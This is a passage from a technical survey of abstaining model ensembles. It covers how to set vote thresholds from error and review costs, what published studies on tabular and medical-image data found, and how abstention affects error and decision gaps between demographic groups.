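A vote of 8–2 shows how often models from one training process agree. They may agree on a mistake, so the vote does not mean that the prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong. To find the error rate, a developer can run the pool on people whose outcomes are known and whose records were not used in training, then count how often the majority was wrong at each vote split.

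The table gives an invented example with ten models and 1,000 such people, using the same costs of 2 and 10 and a reviewer error rate of 10%.

| Vote | People | Majority wrong | Error rate | Total cost if the ensemble abstains at this split and all closer ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 1,490 |
| 6–4 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 1,440 |
| 7–3 | 70 | 23 | 33% | 1,420 |
| 8–2 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 1,470 |
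| 9–1 | 150 | 24 | 16% | 1,680 |
| 10–0 | 600 | 48 | 8% | 3,000 |

Predicting for everyone produces 155 errors and costs 1,550. Under the cost rule, the ensemble abstains on votes of 7–3 or closer, where the error rate is above 30%. It then makes 97 errors, which cost 970. The 150 reviews cost 300, and the reviewers' 15 errors cost another 150, for a total of 1,420. With ten models, an alpha of 0.05 and a kappa of 0.75 both require nine matching votes and cost 1,470. Requiring unanimity costs 1,680, more than never abstaining.

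A thousand people are barely enough for this calculation. The 23 errors among 70 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 22% to 45%, so the 7–3 votes could belong on either side of the threshold. With 200 people, only about 14 would have a 7–3 vote. A lender has a further problem because it usually learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

Calibrating a model on a small sample can do damage. *Calibration* adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of people with an estimate of 0.8 have the predicted outcome. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) trained up to 20 models of different types on each of nine credit datasets and set aside a fifth of the records for calibration. On five datasets where the original probabilities were poor, calibration improved them and reduced disagreement between the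 models.

The adjustments made the probabilities less accurate and increased disagreement on German credit and a small set of credit card records, where the original probabilities were already good and only 200 and 264 people, respectively, were available for calibration. Cavus attributes this to flexible methods fitting the noise in small samples, and suggests that a simple curve with two adjustable numbers is safer. He calibrated each model separately, which can change its vote. Counting errors at each vote split doesn't change the votes, so it can't create new disagreement, but a small sample can still lead to the wrong threshold. A developer with few records can merge neighbouring splits or fit a smooth curve through the error rates.

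### How published designs set the threshold

None of the published ensembles uses the cost rule. Black and colleagues fix alpha, which limits the risk of contradicting the true majority. But with alpha fixed, a larger pool can give a prediction on a narrower majority, so training more models changes who gets a prediction even though the costs of reviews and errors stay the same.

A fixed kappa avoids most of this dependence on pool size, but the usual value of 0.75 was only illustrative. The majority it requires may have an error rate of 5% in one dataset and 30% in another. An institution can convert the cost rule into a kappa once it has counted the errors at each vote split. In the invented example, the institution would require at least eight matching votes. Eight matching votes score 0.64, so any kappa between about 0.54 and 0.64 would set that requirement.

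Lockfisch and colleagues require all the models to agree, a rule that becomes stricter as the pool grows. They chose it for its simplicity and suggest that a statistical test may work better in practice.

Many institutions would start from the number of cases their staff can review. If a lender can review 50 of every 1,000 applications, it can send its staff the 50 on which the models disagree most. Rosenblatt and Witter set thresholds similarly in their experiments, choosing what fraction of people to abstain on and then abstaining on those with the highest uncertainty scores.

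Ties complicate this method. Ten models voting on two classes can produce only six different scores, so the lender may have 30 review places left for 70 applicants with identical 7–3 votes. Unless the lender has another reason to prefer some of them, choosing 30 brings back the arbitrariness the ensemble was meant to remove. Ranking each day's applications separately would also make an applicant's treatment depend on who else applied that day. A threshold set from past data avoids that problem, but the number of reviews then varies.

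The lender can use the cost rule to check whether the review team is too small. If predictions just outside the 50 places have a 42% chance of being wrong, each extra review would prevent errors worth (0.42 − 0.10) × 10 = 3.2 and cost 2, so the lender should hire more reviewers.

Banerjee and colleagues cap the share of cases sent to review at the ensemble's error rate plus 15 percentage points, and use the strictest threshold that stays within the cap. An ensemble that is wrong 17% of the time can therefore refer up to 32% of cases. Some allowance makes sense because no score flags all the wrong predictions and no others, but 15 points is arbitrary. If an ensemble were wrong only 1% of the time, it could refer 16% of cases, and at most one referral in 16 would correct an error. At the costs above, those 16 reviews would cost 32 to prevent an error that costs 10.

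In the published results, the whole pool also exceeded the cap in all five combinations of task and model with detailed outcomes. It sent 24% to 38% of cases to review, which was two to nine percentage points above the cap. An institution that adopts the rule should check the referral rate on new cases before planning its staffing.

The table compares abstention rates across these designs. The medical rates follow from how often the networks agreed.

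| Dataset | Study | Pool | Rule | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Rosenblatt and Witter | Bootstrapped tree models | Self-consistency, with at most 25% undecided | 2% |
| Income | Black and colleagues | 10 neural networks, different seeds | Alpha 0.05 | 4% |
| Income | Cooper and colleagues | 101 bootstrapped random forests | Kappa 0.75 | about 23% |
| Income | Banerjee and colleagues | 100 fine-tuned T0 models, different seeds | Ensemble error + 0.15 | 35% |
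| COMPAS | Cooper and colleagues | 101 bagged ensembles of forests | Kappa 0.75 | 11% |
| COMPAS | Rosenblatt and Witter | Bootstrapped tree models | Self-consistency, with at most 25% undecided | 13% |
| COMPAS | Cooper and colleagues | 101 bootstrapped logistic regressions | Kappa 0.75 | 22–23% |
| COMPAS | Cooper and colleagues | 101 bootstrapped random forests | Kappa 0.75 | 54% |
| German credit | Black and colleagues | 10 neural networks, different seeds | Alpha 0.05 | 29% |
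| German credit | Cooper and colleagues | 101 bootstrapped decision trees | Kappa 0.75 | 65% |
| Sentence pairs | Banerjee and colleagues | 100 fine-tuned BERT models, different seeds | Ensemble error + 0.15 | 38% |
| Blood cells | Lockfisch and colleagues | 2 networks, different starting weights | Unanimity | 0.4–0.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | Lockfisch and colleagues | 2 networks, different starting weights | Unanimity | 7–11% |
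| Breast ultrasound | Lockfisch and colleagues | 50 networks, different starting weights | Unanimity | up to 50% |

Across versions of the same income data, the abstention rate ranges from 2% to 35%. A company that reports a low rate may have an easy task, a lenient rule or a pool of nearly identical models, so the rate means little unless the company also describes the pool and the rule.

### Abstaining on medical images

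The largest test of abstention outside tabular data is the medical imaging study by Lockfisch and colleagues, who trained 1,500 networks. The main experiments used five kinds of image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and OCT scans of the retina. For each kind, they trained 50 networks of each of four designs, 1,000 in all. They used the other 500 to compare a small and a large version of one design. Every network started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and the networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer.

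Even this small change affected many predictions. The researchers call an image unstable if the 50 networks do not all agree on it. The unstable share ranged from 1.2% of blood cell images with the ConvNeXt design to 50% of ultrasound images with EfficientNetB2. The second figure is high partly because a single differing prediction makes an image unstable. Two EfficientNetB2 networks drawn at random disagreed on about 11% of the ultrasound images. The ultrasound dataset was also small, with only 546 training images.

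The researchers scored each image by its self-consistency, adjusted for the number of classes. They subtracted the lowest possible share of agreeing pairs and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. If 45 of the 50 networks choose one class and five choose another, the score is 0.64 when there are two classes and 0.79 when there are eight. A hospital that used one threshold on this scale would therefore accept narrower majorities on tasks with more classes.

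The researchers then drew ensembles of two, five and ten networks that made a prediction only when all their networks agreed. Larger ensembles left more images undecided and were right more often about the rest. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose quickly for some images but hardly at all for those that the networks usually misclassified.

Like selective ensembles, unanimous ensembles of ten hardly ever contradict each other. When one ensemble decided an ultrasound image, a second ensemble gave the same answer only 87% to 94% of the time, but it must have abstained in almost all the other cases.

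This helps show how often two ensembles abstain on different people, which the selective ensemble's published results left open. One ensemble abstained on 6% to 13% of the ultrasound images that another decided. The figure was 2% to 4% for CT scans and less than 1% for blood cells. With two of the four designs, this made the ultrasound ensembles less consistent than single networks, which contradicted each other on 10% to 11% of images. A patient may well prefer a second look to a contradictory diagnosis, but who gets a second look still depends on chance.

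Better networks can reduce abstention without a change in the threshold. With the larger version of EfficientNet, accuracy on the OCT scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about ten points. On the ultrasound images, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and the unanimous share by about 13 points. Agreement rose with accuracy in both cases, although Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued that more flexible models can disagree more even as accuracy improves.

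On the other three kinds of image, the larger networks changed both accuracy and the unanimous share by less than one percentage point. But they did change which patients got a unanimous vote. About 5% of the X-rays moved into or out of that group. A hospital that upgrades its networks should therefore recount the errors at each vote split, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### Errors that every model shares

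The X-ray networks show the limits of any rule based on disagreement. They were wrong on about 17% of readings, but two networks of the same design disagreed on only 3% to 4%. Each reading was a yes-or-no answer about one condition, so whenever two networks disagreed, exactly one was wrong. At a disagreement rate of 3%, the first network was wrong and the second right on about 1.5% of readings. The second network therefore disagreed with roughly one in ten of the first network's mistakes.

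On the ultrasound images, disagreement with the second network revealed between 28% and 46% of the first network's mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two models should disagree about as often as each one is wrong if their vote shares match the true class frequencies. In that case, a second network would reveal half the errors. The X-ray networks disagreed far less often than this result predicts, so their agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

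The researchers attribute the shared errors to biases that all the networks learned. The training labels are one possible source. Some X-rays had uncertain labels, which the researchers counted as positive for three of the five conditions they tested and as negative for the other two. All 50 networks learned from the same converted labels, so if a conversion was often wrong for one kind of patient, they could all repeat the mistake.

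No threshold on disagreement catches an error that every model makes, and adding similar networks does not help. An institution can use records with known outcomes to find how common these errors are, but not which future patients they will affect. If the error rate when the models all agree is above the cost rule's threshold, the institution should send every case to review instead of using the ensemble's predictions.

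Including different kinds of network in the pool reveals some shared errors. When the researchers moved from the small EfficientNet to the large one, the large networks disagreed about some images that all 50 small networks had misread. A pool with both sizes would have abstained on those images if it required unanimity. A hospital could also have doctors check a random sample of unanimous predictions, which would reveal kinds of shared error that the original test records did not contain.

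### Disagreement or a single model's estimate

A single model can also measure uncertainty. If it estimates an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.55, a prediction that she will repay has a 45% chance of being wrong, assuming the estimate is accurate. The cost rule can use that figure without a pool of models.

Rosenblatt and Witter built the FairlyUncertain benchmark to compare such estimates with ensemble scores. It includes standard datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and others with numerical ones. By default it uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On the yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark compares four scores. Three come from ensembles trained on random resamples: the standard deviation of the models' predictions, the selective ensemble's p-value, and one minus self-consistency. The fourth, direct estimation, takes one model's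 probability p and calculates √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 0.5.

The benchmark requires that a score barely change when the developer slightly changes the training settings, and that it match how unpredictable people's outcomes are.

To test the first requirement, the researchers varied the maximum depth of the trees, which had little effect on accuracy. They calculated the standard deviation of each person's score across the depths and reported the largest. On census data from the American Community Survey (ACS), this was 0.10 for direct estimation, 0.26 for self-consistency and 0.45 for the p-value.

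These figures exaggerate the difference between the scores. A p-value runs from 0 to 1, while the other two scores run from 0 to about 0.5. Halving the p-value's figure to put it on the same scale gives about 0.22, slightly less than the figure for self-consistency. The direct estimation score also changes little when p is near 0.5. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of error falls from 50% to 30%, but the score falls only from 0.50 to 0.46.

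The result is still a reason for caution about self-consistency. A standard deviation of 0.26 is close to the highest possible on its scale, so for at least one person the pool must have moved between nearly unanimous and almost evenly split as the depth changed. The figure doesn't show how many others were affected. A better test for abstention would keep the abstention rate fixed and count the people who move between the decided and undecided groups when the depth changes.

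For the second requirement, the researchers sorted people into five groups by score and compared each group's score with how far its outcomes varied from the predictions. Direct estimation tracked this variation closely, while the p-value and self-consistency appeared unrelated to it. Direct estimation also did better in a second comparison, which treated every score as a standard deviation. The researchers acknowledge that the p-value and self-consistency are not standard deviations, and that direct estimation is designed to do well on that measure.

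Abstaining on people with high scores still reduced errors with every method. The table shows error rates for people who received a prediction, with the share of people who received one in brackets.

| Dataset | One model, everyone decided | Self-consistency | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 22.0% | 18.8% (89%) | 17.6% (83%) |
| ACS public health insurance | 26.5% | 25.1% (93%) | 23.6% (87%) |
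| Older income data | 13.9% | 13.4% (98%) | 10.6% (90%) |
| Bank customers | 9.2% | 7.6% (96%) | 6.7% (92%) |
| COMPAS | 31.6% | 28.7% (87%) | 29.2% (89%) |
| German credit | 25.1% | 21.6% (90%) | 23.2% (93%) |

In every row, the method with the lower error also made decisions about fewer people. The researchers let each method abstain on up to 25% of people and chose the abstention rate with the best combination of error and two measures of group fairness. The table therefore can't show which method is better at finding errors.

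On ACS Income, self-consistency made 16.8 errors per 100 people. Direct estimation made 14.6 but abstained on 6.4 more people per 100. By the identity at the start of the section, self-consistency would match that error rate if it also abstained on 6.4 more people per 100 and would otherwise have been wrong about 34% of them. That is plausible for people on whom the models are noticeably split. The error rates also varied between runs by more than the gap between the two methods. On the older income data, a tie would require about 44%, which is harder to reach, so direct estimation has a stronger case there. The COMPAS and German credit results lean towards self-consistency.

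A fair comparison needs the same abstention rate for each method, so Rosenblatt and Witter also plotted error against abstention rate. Error fell as the abstention rate rose for every method except a control that abstained at random. But the curves for self-consistency and the p-value had flat stretches, because many people had identical scores. Once an ensemble has abstained on everyone with a split vote, its score cannot be used to find which of the unanimous predictions are most likely to be wrong, but a single model's probability still can.

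If an institution only wants to avoid errors, these results give it little reason to train a pool of models. It should first try a single well-calibrated model at an abstention rate it can accept, and add an ensemble only if that catches more errors on its own data.

Rosenblatt and Witter object that the scores used by the selective ensemble and the kappa rule mostly reflect accidents of training rather than how unpredictable a person's outcome is. The methods' designers could reply that they had a different aim, which was to measure those accidents. If every reasonable model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.52, direct estimation would abstain, although choosing a different model would not have changed the prediction.

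The two approaches can also differ in the other direction. One model may put an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.9 while most equally accurate models put it at 0.3. If the bank happens to use the first model, direct estimation will classify the prediction as safe, and the bank will find out that the prediction depends on its choice of model only if it compares other models. The cost rule ignores this problem unless the bank counts an arbitrary decision as a cost in itself. A bank that wants to avoid both errors and arbitrary decisions could require a confident estimate as well as broad agreement among the models, but this would leave more applicants undecided than either requirement alone.

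## How abstention changes gaps between groups

Abstention can change three gaps between demographic groups: the gaps in error rates among people who get a prediction, in abstention rates, and in final outcomes once a reviewer has decided the remaining cases. Benchmark studies can measure the first two but not the third, because the datasets don't record what a reviewer would have decided.

### Equal error rates, unequal outcomes

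Suppose a bank uses an abstaining ensemble on two groups, each with 1,000 applicants who would repay. The ensemble abstains on 100 people in group A and 300 in group B, and wrongly refuses some of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 100 | 300 |
| Decided | 900 | 700 |
| Wrongly refused by the ensemble | 45 | 35 |
| Error rate among the decided | 5% | 5% |
| Final error rate if the bank refuses all the undecided | 14.5% | 33.5% |
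| Final error rate if reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of them | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Final error rate if reviewers make no mistakes | 4.5% | 3.5% |

An audit of only the applicants the ensemble decided on would find no gap between the groups. But if the bank treats an abstention as a refusal, qualified applicants in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused a loan as those in the other group. If careful reviewers decide the abstained cases instead, the gap shrinks to one percentage point. With perfect reviewers, qualified applicants in group B are refused less often than those in the other group.

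For each group, the final error rate is

a × r + (1 − a) × e

where a is the abstention rate, r is the reviewers' error rate on the undecided and e is the ensemble's error rate on the decided. Here the two groups come out equal only if r is 5%, the same as the ensemble's own rate. Above that, the group with more abstentions loses, and below it that group gains. Reviewers may also treat the groups differently. If they wrongly refuse 10% of the undecided in group A and 20% in group B, the final rates are 5.5% and 9.5%.

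### Who is left undecided

In Cooper and colleagues' random forest results, only the income data showed a large gap in abstention rates. The simple version abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women. The super version cut this gap from 17 points to three, but it was still more than twice as likely to abstain for men as for women.

A gap at one kappa may disappear at another, so Cooper and colleagues also compare the groups at every possible kappa. They plot the share of people in each group at or below each level of self-consistency, then measure the area between the two curves. On the income data, that area was 0.063 for the simple version and 0.014 for the super version.

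They argue that uneven abstention is better than giving one group more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions, and that large differences between groups were rare in their benchmarks. This argument holds if a bank sends the people it can't classify to good reviewers, but not if it refuses them all.

Men were the majority in these records, but their incomes were harder to predict. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a similar pattern among schoolchildren. Its models predict pupils' answers on Eedi, a learning platform, and abstain on about 20% of cases. They abstained at similar rates for every gender category (19–22%), but more often in school years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than in years 5 to 8 (15–18%). The paper attributes the age difference to how hard each group is to predict, and does not treat it as unfair.

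O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted people in the income data into sets with identical values on every recorded variable. Sets of 25 people or fewer contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people. A model has little evidence about such small sets, which is another reason a rule that abstains when confidence is low may abstain more often on minorities.

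Abstaining more often for one group may be unlawful even if the threshold is the same for everyone. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse this under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They describe abstention as a two-track process in which some people get a decision informed by a model and others wait longer for an unaided official, whose judgment may vary more. They argue that if one ethnic group is put on the slower track more often, that disadvantage can count as a detriment in law. A bank would then have to justify its threshold even if both groups ended up with equal shares of loans.

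### Error gaps among the decided

The table gives Cooper and colleagues' published error rates by group. The income and mortgage results come from random forests and the COMPAS results from logistic regressions, all with a kappa of 0.75. Single-model figures are averages, and the ensembles' figures cover only the people on whom they did not abstain.

| Data and type of error | Group | Single models | Simple | Super |
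|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, false negatives | Women | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| | Men | 11.6% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| | *Gap* | *6.3* | *4.1* | *5.8* |
| Mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic or Latino | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| | Other applicants | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| | *Gap* | *0.7* | *1.1* | *2.2* |
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| | White | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
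| | *Gap* | *2.1* | *3.0* | *1.8* |

Both versions lowered the error rate of every group, but the gap did not always shrink. On the mortgage data, the super version cut false negatives by 2.1 points for Hispanic or Latino applicants and by 3.6 points for the others, so the gap tripled. The simple version widened the COMPAS gap in the same way, but the increase was smaller than the variation in results between splits of the data. Whether a wider gap makes matters worse is partly a moral question. A Hispanic or Latino applicant who gets a prediction from the super version is less likely to get a false negative than before, but their disadvantage relative to other applicants has grown.

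Cooper and colleagues conclude from these and other benchmarks that most apparent unfairness in the standard datasets is variance, meaning that it comes from chance in training a particular model. Researchers often report the gap for only one model or a few. Suppose one model has false positive rates of 16% for group A and 10% for group B, and an equally accurate model has the reverse. Each model has a gap of six points, but the average rate across the two models is 13% for both groups. When Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, error rates were close to equal between groups on all but two tasks, one of which used the income data.

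The example also shows a limit to the argument, because a court that uses either of those two models has a six-point gap, whatever the average is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that achieves the averages in the "single models" column. An ensemble does produce one usable system with a stable gap, which is an advantage over picking one model and hoping its gap is small.

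The paper defines the false negative rate in the usual way, as a share of the people whose true outcome is positive, but its income figures don't seem to fit that definition. Single forests misjudged 21.2% of men overall. If they missed only 11.6% of the high-earning men, they must have wrongly predicted a high income for more than 21% of the low-earning men. That would be odd, because low earners are the majority and models usually make fewer mistakes on the more common class.

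The numbers make more sense as shares of all the men and all the women. About 31.4% of the men and 11.4% of the women in these records are high earners. Dividing the numbers by those shares implies that the forests missed about 37% of high-earning men and 47% of high-earning women. The gap would then be about ten points instead of 6.3, and women would be the ones worse off. The ensembles' numbers can't be converted without knowing how many of the people they made predictions for were high earners, so the apparent narrowing from 6.3 to 4.1 points is weak evidence that abstention made the income predictions fairer. If the other two datasets' rates were calculated this way, their gaps also partly reflect how common each outcome is in each group.

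### A benchmark that found no improvement

Rosenblatt and Witter reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their FairlyUncertain benchmark. Abstaining lowered overall error but had no reliable effect on *statistical parity*, which requires a model to predict the positive outcome equally often for each group. As the abstention rate rose, the parity gap grew on some datasets and shrank on others, much as it did under random abstention.

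Abstention won't necessarily close this gap. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. If an ensemble abstains on 20 borderline applicants in each group, half of whom the model would have approved, it approves 40 of the remaining 80 in group A and 20 of the remaining 80 in group B. The approval rates are now 50% and 25%, so the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 25.

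Rosenblatt and Witter also tested methods designed to reduce group gaps. On ACS Income, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures. The exception was *predictive parity*, which compares how often a positive prediction is right in each group. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for a single model, the self-consistency ensemble and exponentiated gradient, one of the methods designed to reduce gaps. Exponentiated gradient retrains a model with changing weights until its error rates are similar across groups.

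| Dataset and groups | Gap | One model | Self-consistency | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income, race | Positive predictions | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| | False negative rate | 16.5 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| | False positive rate | 8.3 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Older income data, gender | Positive predictions | 16.8 | 16.6 | 13.4 |
| | False negative rate | 9.2 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| | False positive rate | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
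| COMPAS, gender | Positive predictions | 19.4 | 21.3 | 8.3 |
| | False negative rate | 18.3 | 21.6 | 8.4 |
| | False positive rate | 12.5 | 12.1 | 3.8 |

Self-consistency barely changed most of the gaps. Exponentiated gradient reduced all nine and made a prediction for everyone. Its error was close to the single model's, slightly lower on both income datasets and 1.6 points higher on COMPAS.

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict with Cooper and colleagues. Statistical parity ignores whether predictions are right. If one group actually earns more, a perfect income model violates parity, and an ensemble that removes only errors would leave the gap in place. Cooper and colleagues measured error rates, so a finding about parity does not contradict theirs. But the benchmark's error gaps did not reliably fall either, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

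The models also differed. Rosenblatt and Witter used XGBoost, and on the older income data their self-consistency ensemble abstained on only 2% of people, compared with about 23% for the simple version with random forests. Abstaining on so few people can't change a gap much. This explanation is weaker for COMPAS, where the ensemble abstained on 13%. On that dataset, Cooper and colleagues compared defendants by race, while Rosenblatt and Witter compared them by gender.

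The baselines also differ. Cooper and colleagues compare group error rates averaged over many models, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Rosenblatt and Witter average the absolute size of each model's gap, so their baseline would be positive even if the true gap were zero. That can't explain the COMPAS result, where the gap in false negative rates averaged 18 points with a standard deviation of about five between runs. A gap that large and steady is far beyond what random variation in training would produce.

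Rosenblatt and Witter also took group fairness into account when they chose each method's abstention rate, and the ensembles still did worse than the dedicated fairness methods. Together, the two studies don't support abstention as a substitute for a fairness method, though Cooper and colleagues are right that a gap measured on one model may be due to chance. An institution should measure the gap over repeated training runs, and if it persists, abstaining is unlikely to remove it.

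### When abstention makes a gap worse

Researchers knew before either study that abstaining could harm some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five datasets of images and text to test models that abstain when their confidence is low. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

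Abstaining can raise a group's error rate when the model's confident predictions about that group are often wrong. Suppose a model is right about 60 of a group's 100 members and wrong about 40, and is confident about 30 of the 60 and 35 of the 40. If it abstains on everyone else, it makes 35 errors in 65 predictions, and the error rate rises from 40% to 54%.

Jones and colleagues trace such confident errors to shortcuts. One of their tasks was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then confidently classifies some patients with fluid but no tube as healthy, and these patients are the most likely to be untreated. An ensemble has the same problem if all its networks learn the shortcut.

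Even when abstention helps every group, the best-served groups may gain most. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Jones and colleagues found that equalising accuracy across groups before abstaining remedied this. When they trained models to do well on the worst-served group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. That training requires knowing each past case's group.

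Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found the same harm in tabular data. They had a random forest predict from ACS data who had a high income, and abstain on the 20% of people it was least certain about. Overall accuracy rose from 78% to 83%, but the false negative rate fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The gap between white men and black women reached 40 points.

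Combining models can also widen gaps between groups without abstention. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, averaged the outputs of ten neural networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. In predicting whether a person was aged 40 or over, the ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than a single network, but the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. The ensemble was slightly fairer on some other face tasks, and the gaps hardly changed on X-rays.

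The researchers link these unequal gains to how much the networks disagree about each group. Averaging can correct a mistake only if some of the networks avoid it, so a group gains little if the networks all make the same mistakes about it. This is a reason not to expect the super version's inner votes to reduce unfairness in general. Schweighofer and colleagues largely removed the added gaps by giving each group its own probability cut-off.

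### Building fairness into abstention

The most direct way to equalise abstention is to give each group its own threshold. A bank could lower kappa for group B until both groups had the same abstention rate. The extra predictions for group B would be the ones on which the models disagree most, so its error rate would probably rise. The bank would also have to use group membership in its decisions, which discrimination law may forbid.

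Another option is a confidence score that varies less between groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tried this with three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They compared the top class's lead over the runner-up with the top class's score alone. Their groups were kinds of image, such as water birds photographed against land, rather than groups of people.

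On the bird images, with a threshold set with the aim of answering 80% of cases, the models using the lead answered the worst-served group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. Using the top score alone reduced this shortfall to between four and six points, but overall error was about two points higher. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, using the top score alone raised error in the worst setting by five to seven points and narrowed the shortfall for only two of the three models.

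Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a score can even out abstention between groups. With enough noise, abstention becomes random, so it treats all groups alike but no longer catches errors. They therefore test whether a new score does better than a noisy version of the old one. The top score passed this test on the bird images but failed it for one of the three models on the second dataset. Designers of fair ensembles could use the same check, since equal abstention rates have little value if random abstention would have achieved them with fewer errors.

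Lenders and colleagues instead look for predictions that may be discriminatory. Their system, IFAC, first searches a model's predictions for suspicious patterns, such as a much higher rate of "low income" predictions for black women in their thirties who work in management than for other managers of that age. It then checks each person who fits a pattern by finding the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the share with high incomes differs between the two sets by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC marks the prediction as unfair.

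IFAC keeps a prediction if it is fair and the model is confident, reverses it if it is unfair and the model is uncertain, and abstains otherwise. The reasoning for reversal is that such predictions are probably wrong. When IFAC and ordinary abstention each left 20% of people undecided, the range of false negative rates across groups was 20 points with IFAC, half that of ordinary abstention. IFAC's accuracy was 80%, three points lower than ordinary abstention's. On criminal records from Wisconsin, the two methods were equally accurate, but the gaps narrowed less.

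A reviewer can see why IFAC withheld a prediction. In one example, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a reviewer might keep the "low income" prediction. In another, the men matched her on both, so a reviewer would have good reason to overrule the prediction. Reviewers don't check the predictions that IFAC reverses, although those also depend on a person's race and sex.

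O'Neill and Costello's classifier instead abstains when the evidence rules out giving everyone with identical records the same prediction, whether positive or negative. For each set of such people, they use Bayesian statistics to estimate the range of outcomes that the evidence supports, then check whether either uniform prediction falls within that range. They apply similar tests to broader, overlapping groups. In one set where the evidence ruled out both predictions, 45% of the 126 men, all charged with misdemeanour battery, reoffended, but a decision tree and a neural network both predicted that none would.

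This approach reverses the usual risk to minorities. A set of five people is rarely enough to rule out either answer, so the classifier decides small sets using the broader groups they belong to. It abstains on large, mixed sets. In the income data, it abstained on 50.4% of people, who fell into just 63 sets. It abstained on 9.6% of people in COMPAS and 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset.

The rule seems too strict for most uses. In a set of 1,000 people of whom 200 reoffend, the evidence rules out both "everyone reoffends" and "no one reoffends", so the classifier would abstain even though predicting "no" would be right 80% of the time. More data would make it abstain more, because larger sets rule out more answers.

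The Bayesian classifier was 77.6% accurate on the people in COMPAS it did classify, compared with 67% to 69% for three standard models. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy on new defendants, because O'Neill and Costello built and tested the classifier on the same records, while the standard models were trained on only about 80% of them. Across four groups defined by race and sex, the decision tree's accuracy ranged from 66.9% to 69.3%, and the Bayesian classifier's from 75.9% to 84.6%. Accuracy was higher for every group with the Bayesian classifier, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups grew from about two points to nearly nine.

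### Fairness methods can increase disagreement

Abstention does not reliably close gaps, so a developer might first apply a fairness method to every model in the pool and then abstain where the corrected models disagree. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that applying fairness methods can make predictions more arbitrary. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, applied fairness methods to each, and measured how much each person's predicted probabilities varied across the models.

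On data about American high-school students, random forests mostly agreed before the correction. Afterwards they still agreed about roughly half the students, but they split almost evenly on 20%. On Brazilian college entrance exams, the correction cut the average gap in error rates from 28 points to four and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%, but variation between models rose sharply for the half of students on whom they varied most.

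A fairness requirement can make equally accurate models disagree more, even though it rules out some models. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single cut-off. Without a fairness requirement, one cut-off gives the lowest error. If that cut-off breaks the fairness limit, the best permitted ones may lie on either side of it, equally accurate and equally fair. The prediction for anyone between those two cut-offs then depends on which one training happens to produce.

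The effect on disagreement depends on the method. Leveraging, one of the methods tested, produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students. Other methods increased disagreement, including Reductions, the approach behind the exponentiated gradient method that did so well in Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison.

Averaging the corrected models largely solved the problem. With 30 models per ensemble on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data, the ensembles' probabilities varied no more than those of the original single models, and the gaps stayed small. This makes the final prediction reproducible, but as with the super version, the individual models may still disagree. Under the simple version of the kappa rule, the same corrected models could leave many more people undecided. A developer who adds a fairness method should therefore measure self-consistency again, separately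 for each group, before keeping the old kappa.

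## What happens to the people left undecided

When an ensemble abstains on a loan applicant, the bank still has to accept or refuse her. She benefits from the abstention only if the bank's decision is more accurate or less arbitrary than the majority vote would have been. The bank can pass her case to a loan officer, with or without the uncertain prediction, or apply a second rule that settles every disputed case automatically. It can also treat abstention as a refusal, which in the earlier two-group example made qualified applicants in one group more than twice as likely to be refused as those in the other.

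### Do reviewers follow the scores they see?

Human review can reduce arbitrariness only if reviewers use their own judgment. If a loan officer follows the score on the screen, the choice between equally accurate models still determines the outcome.

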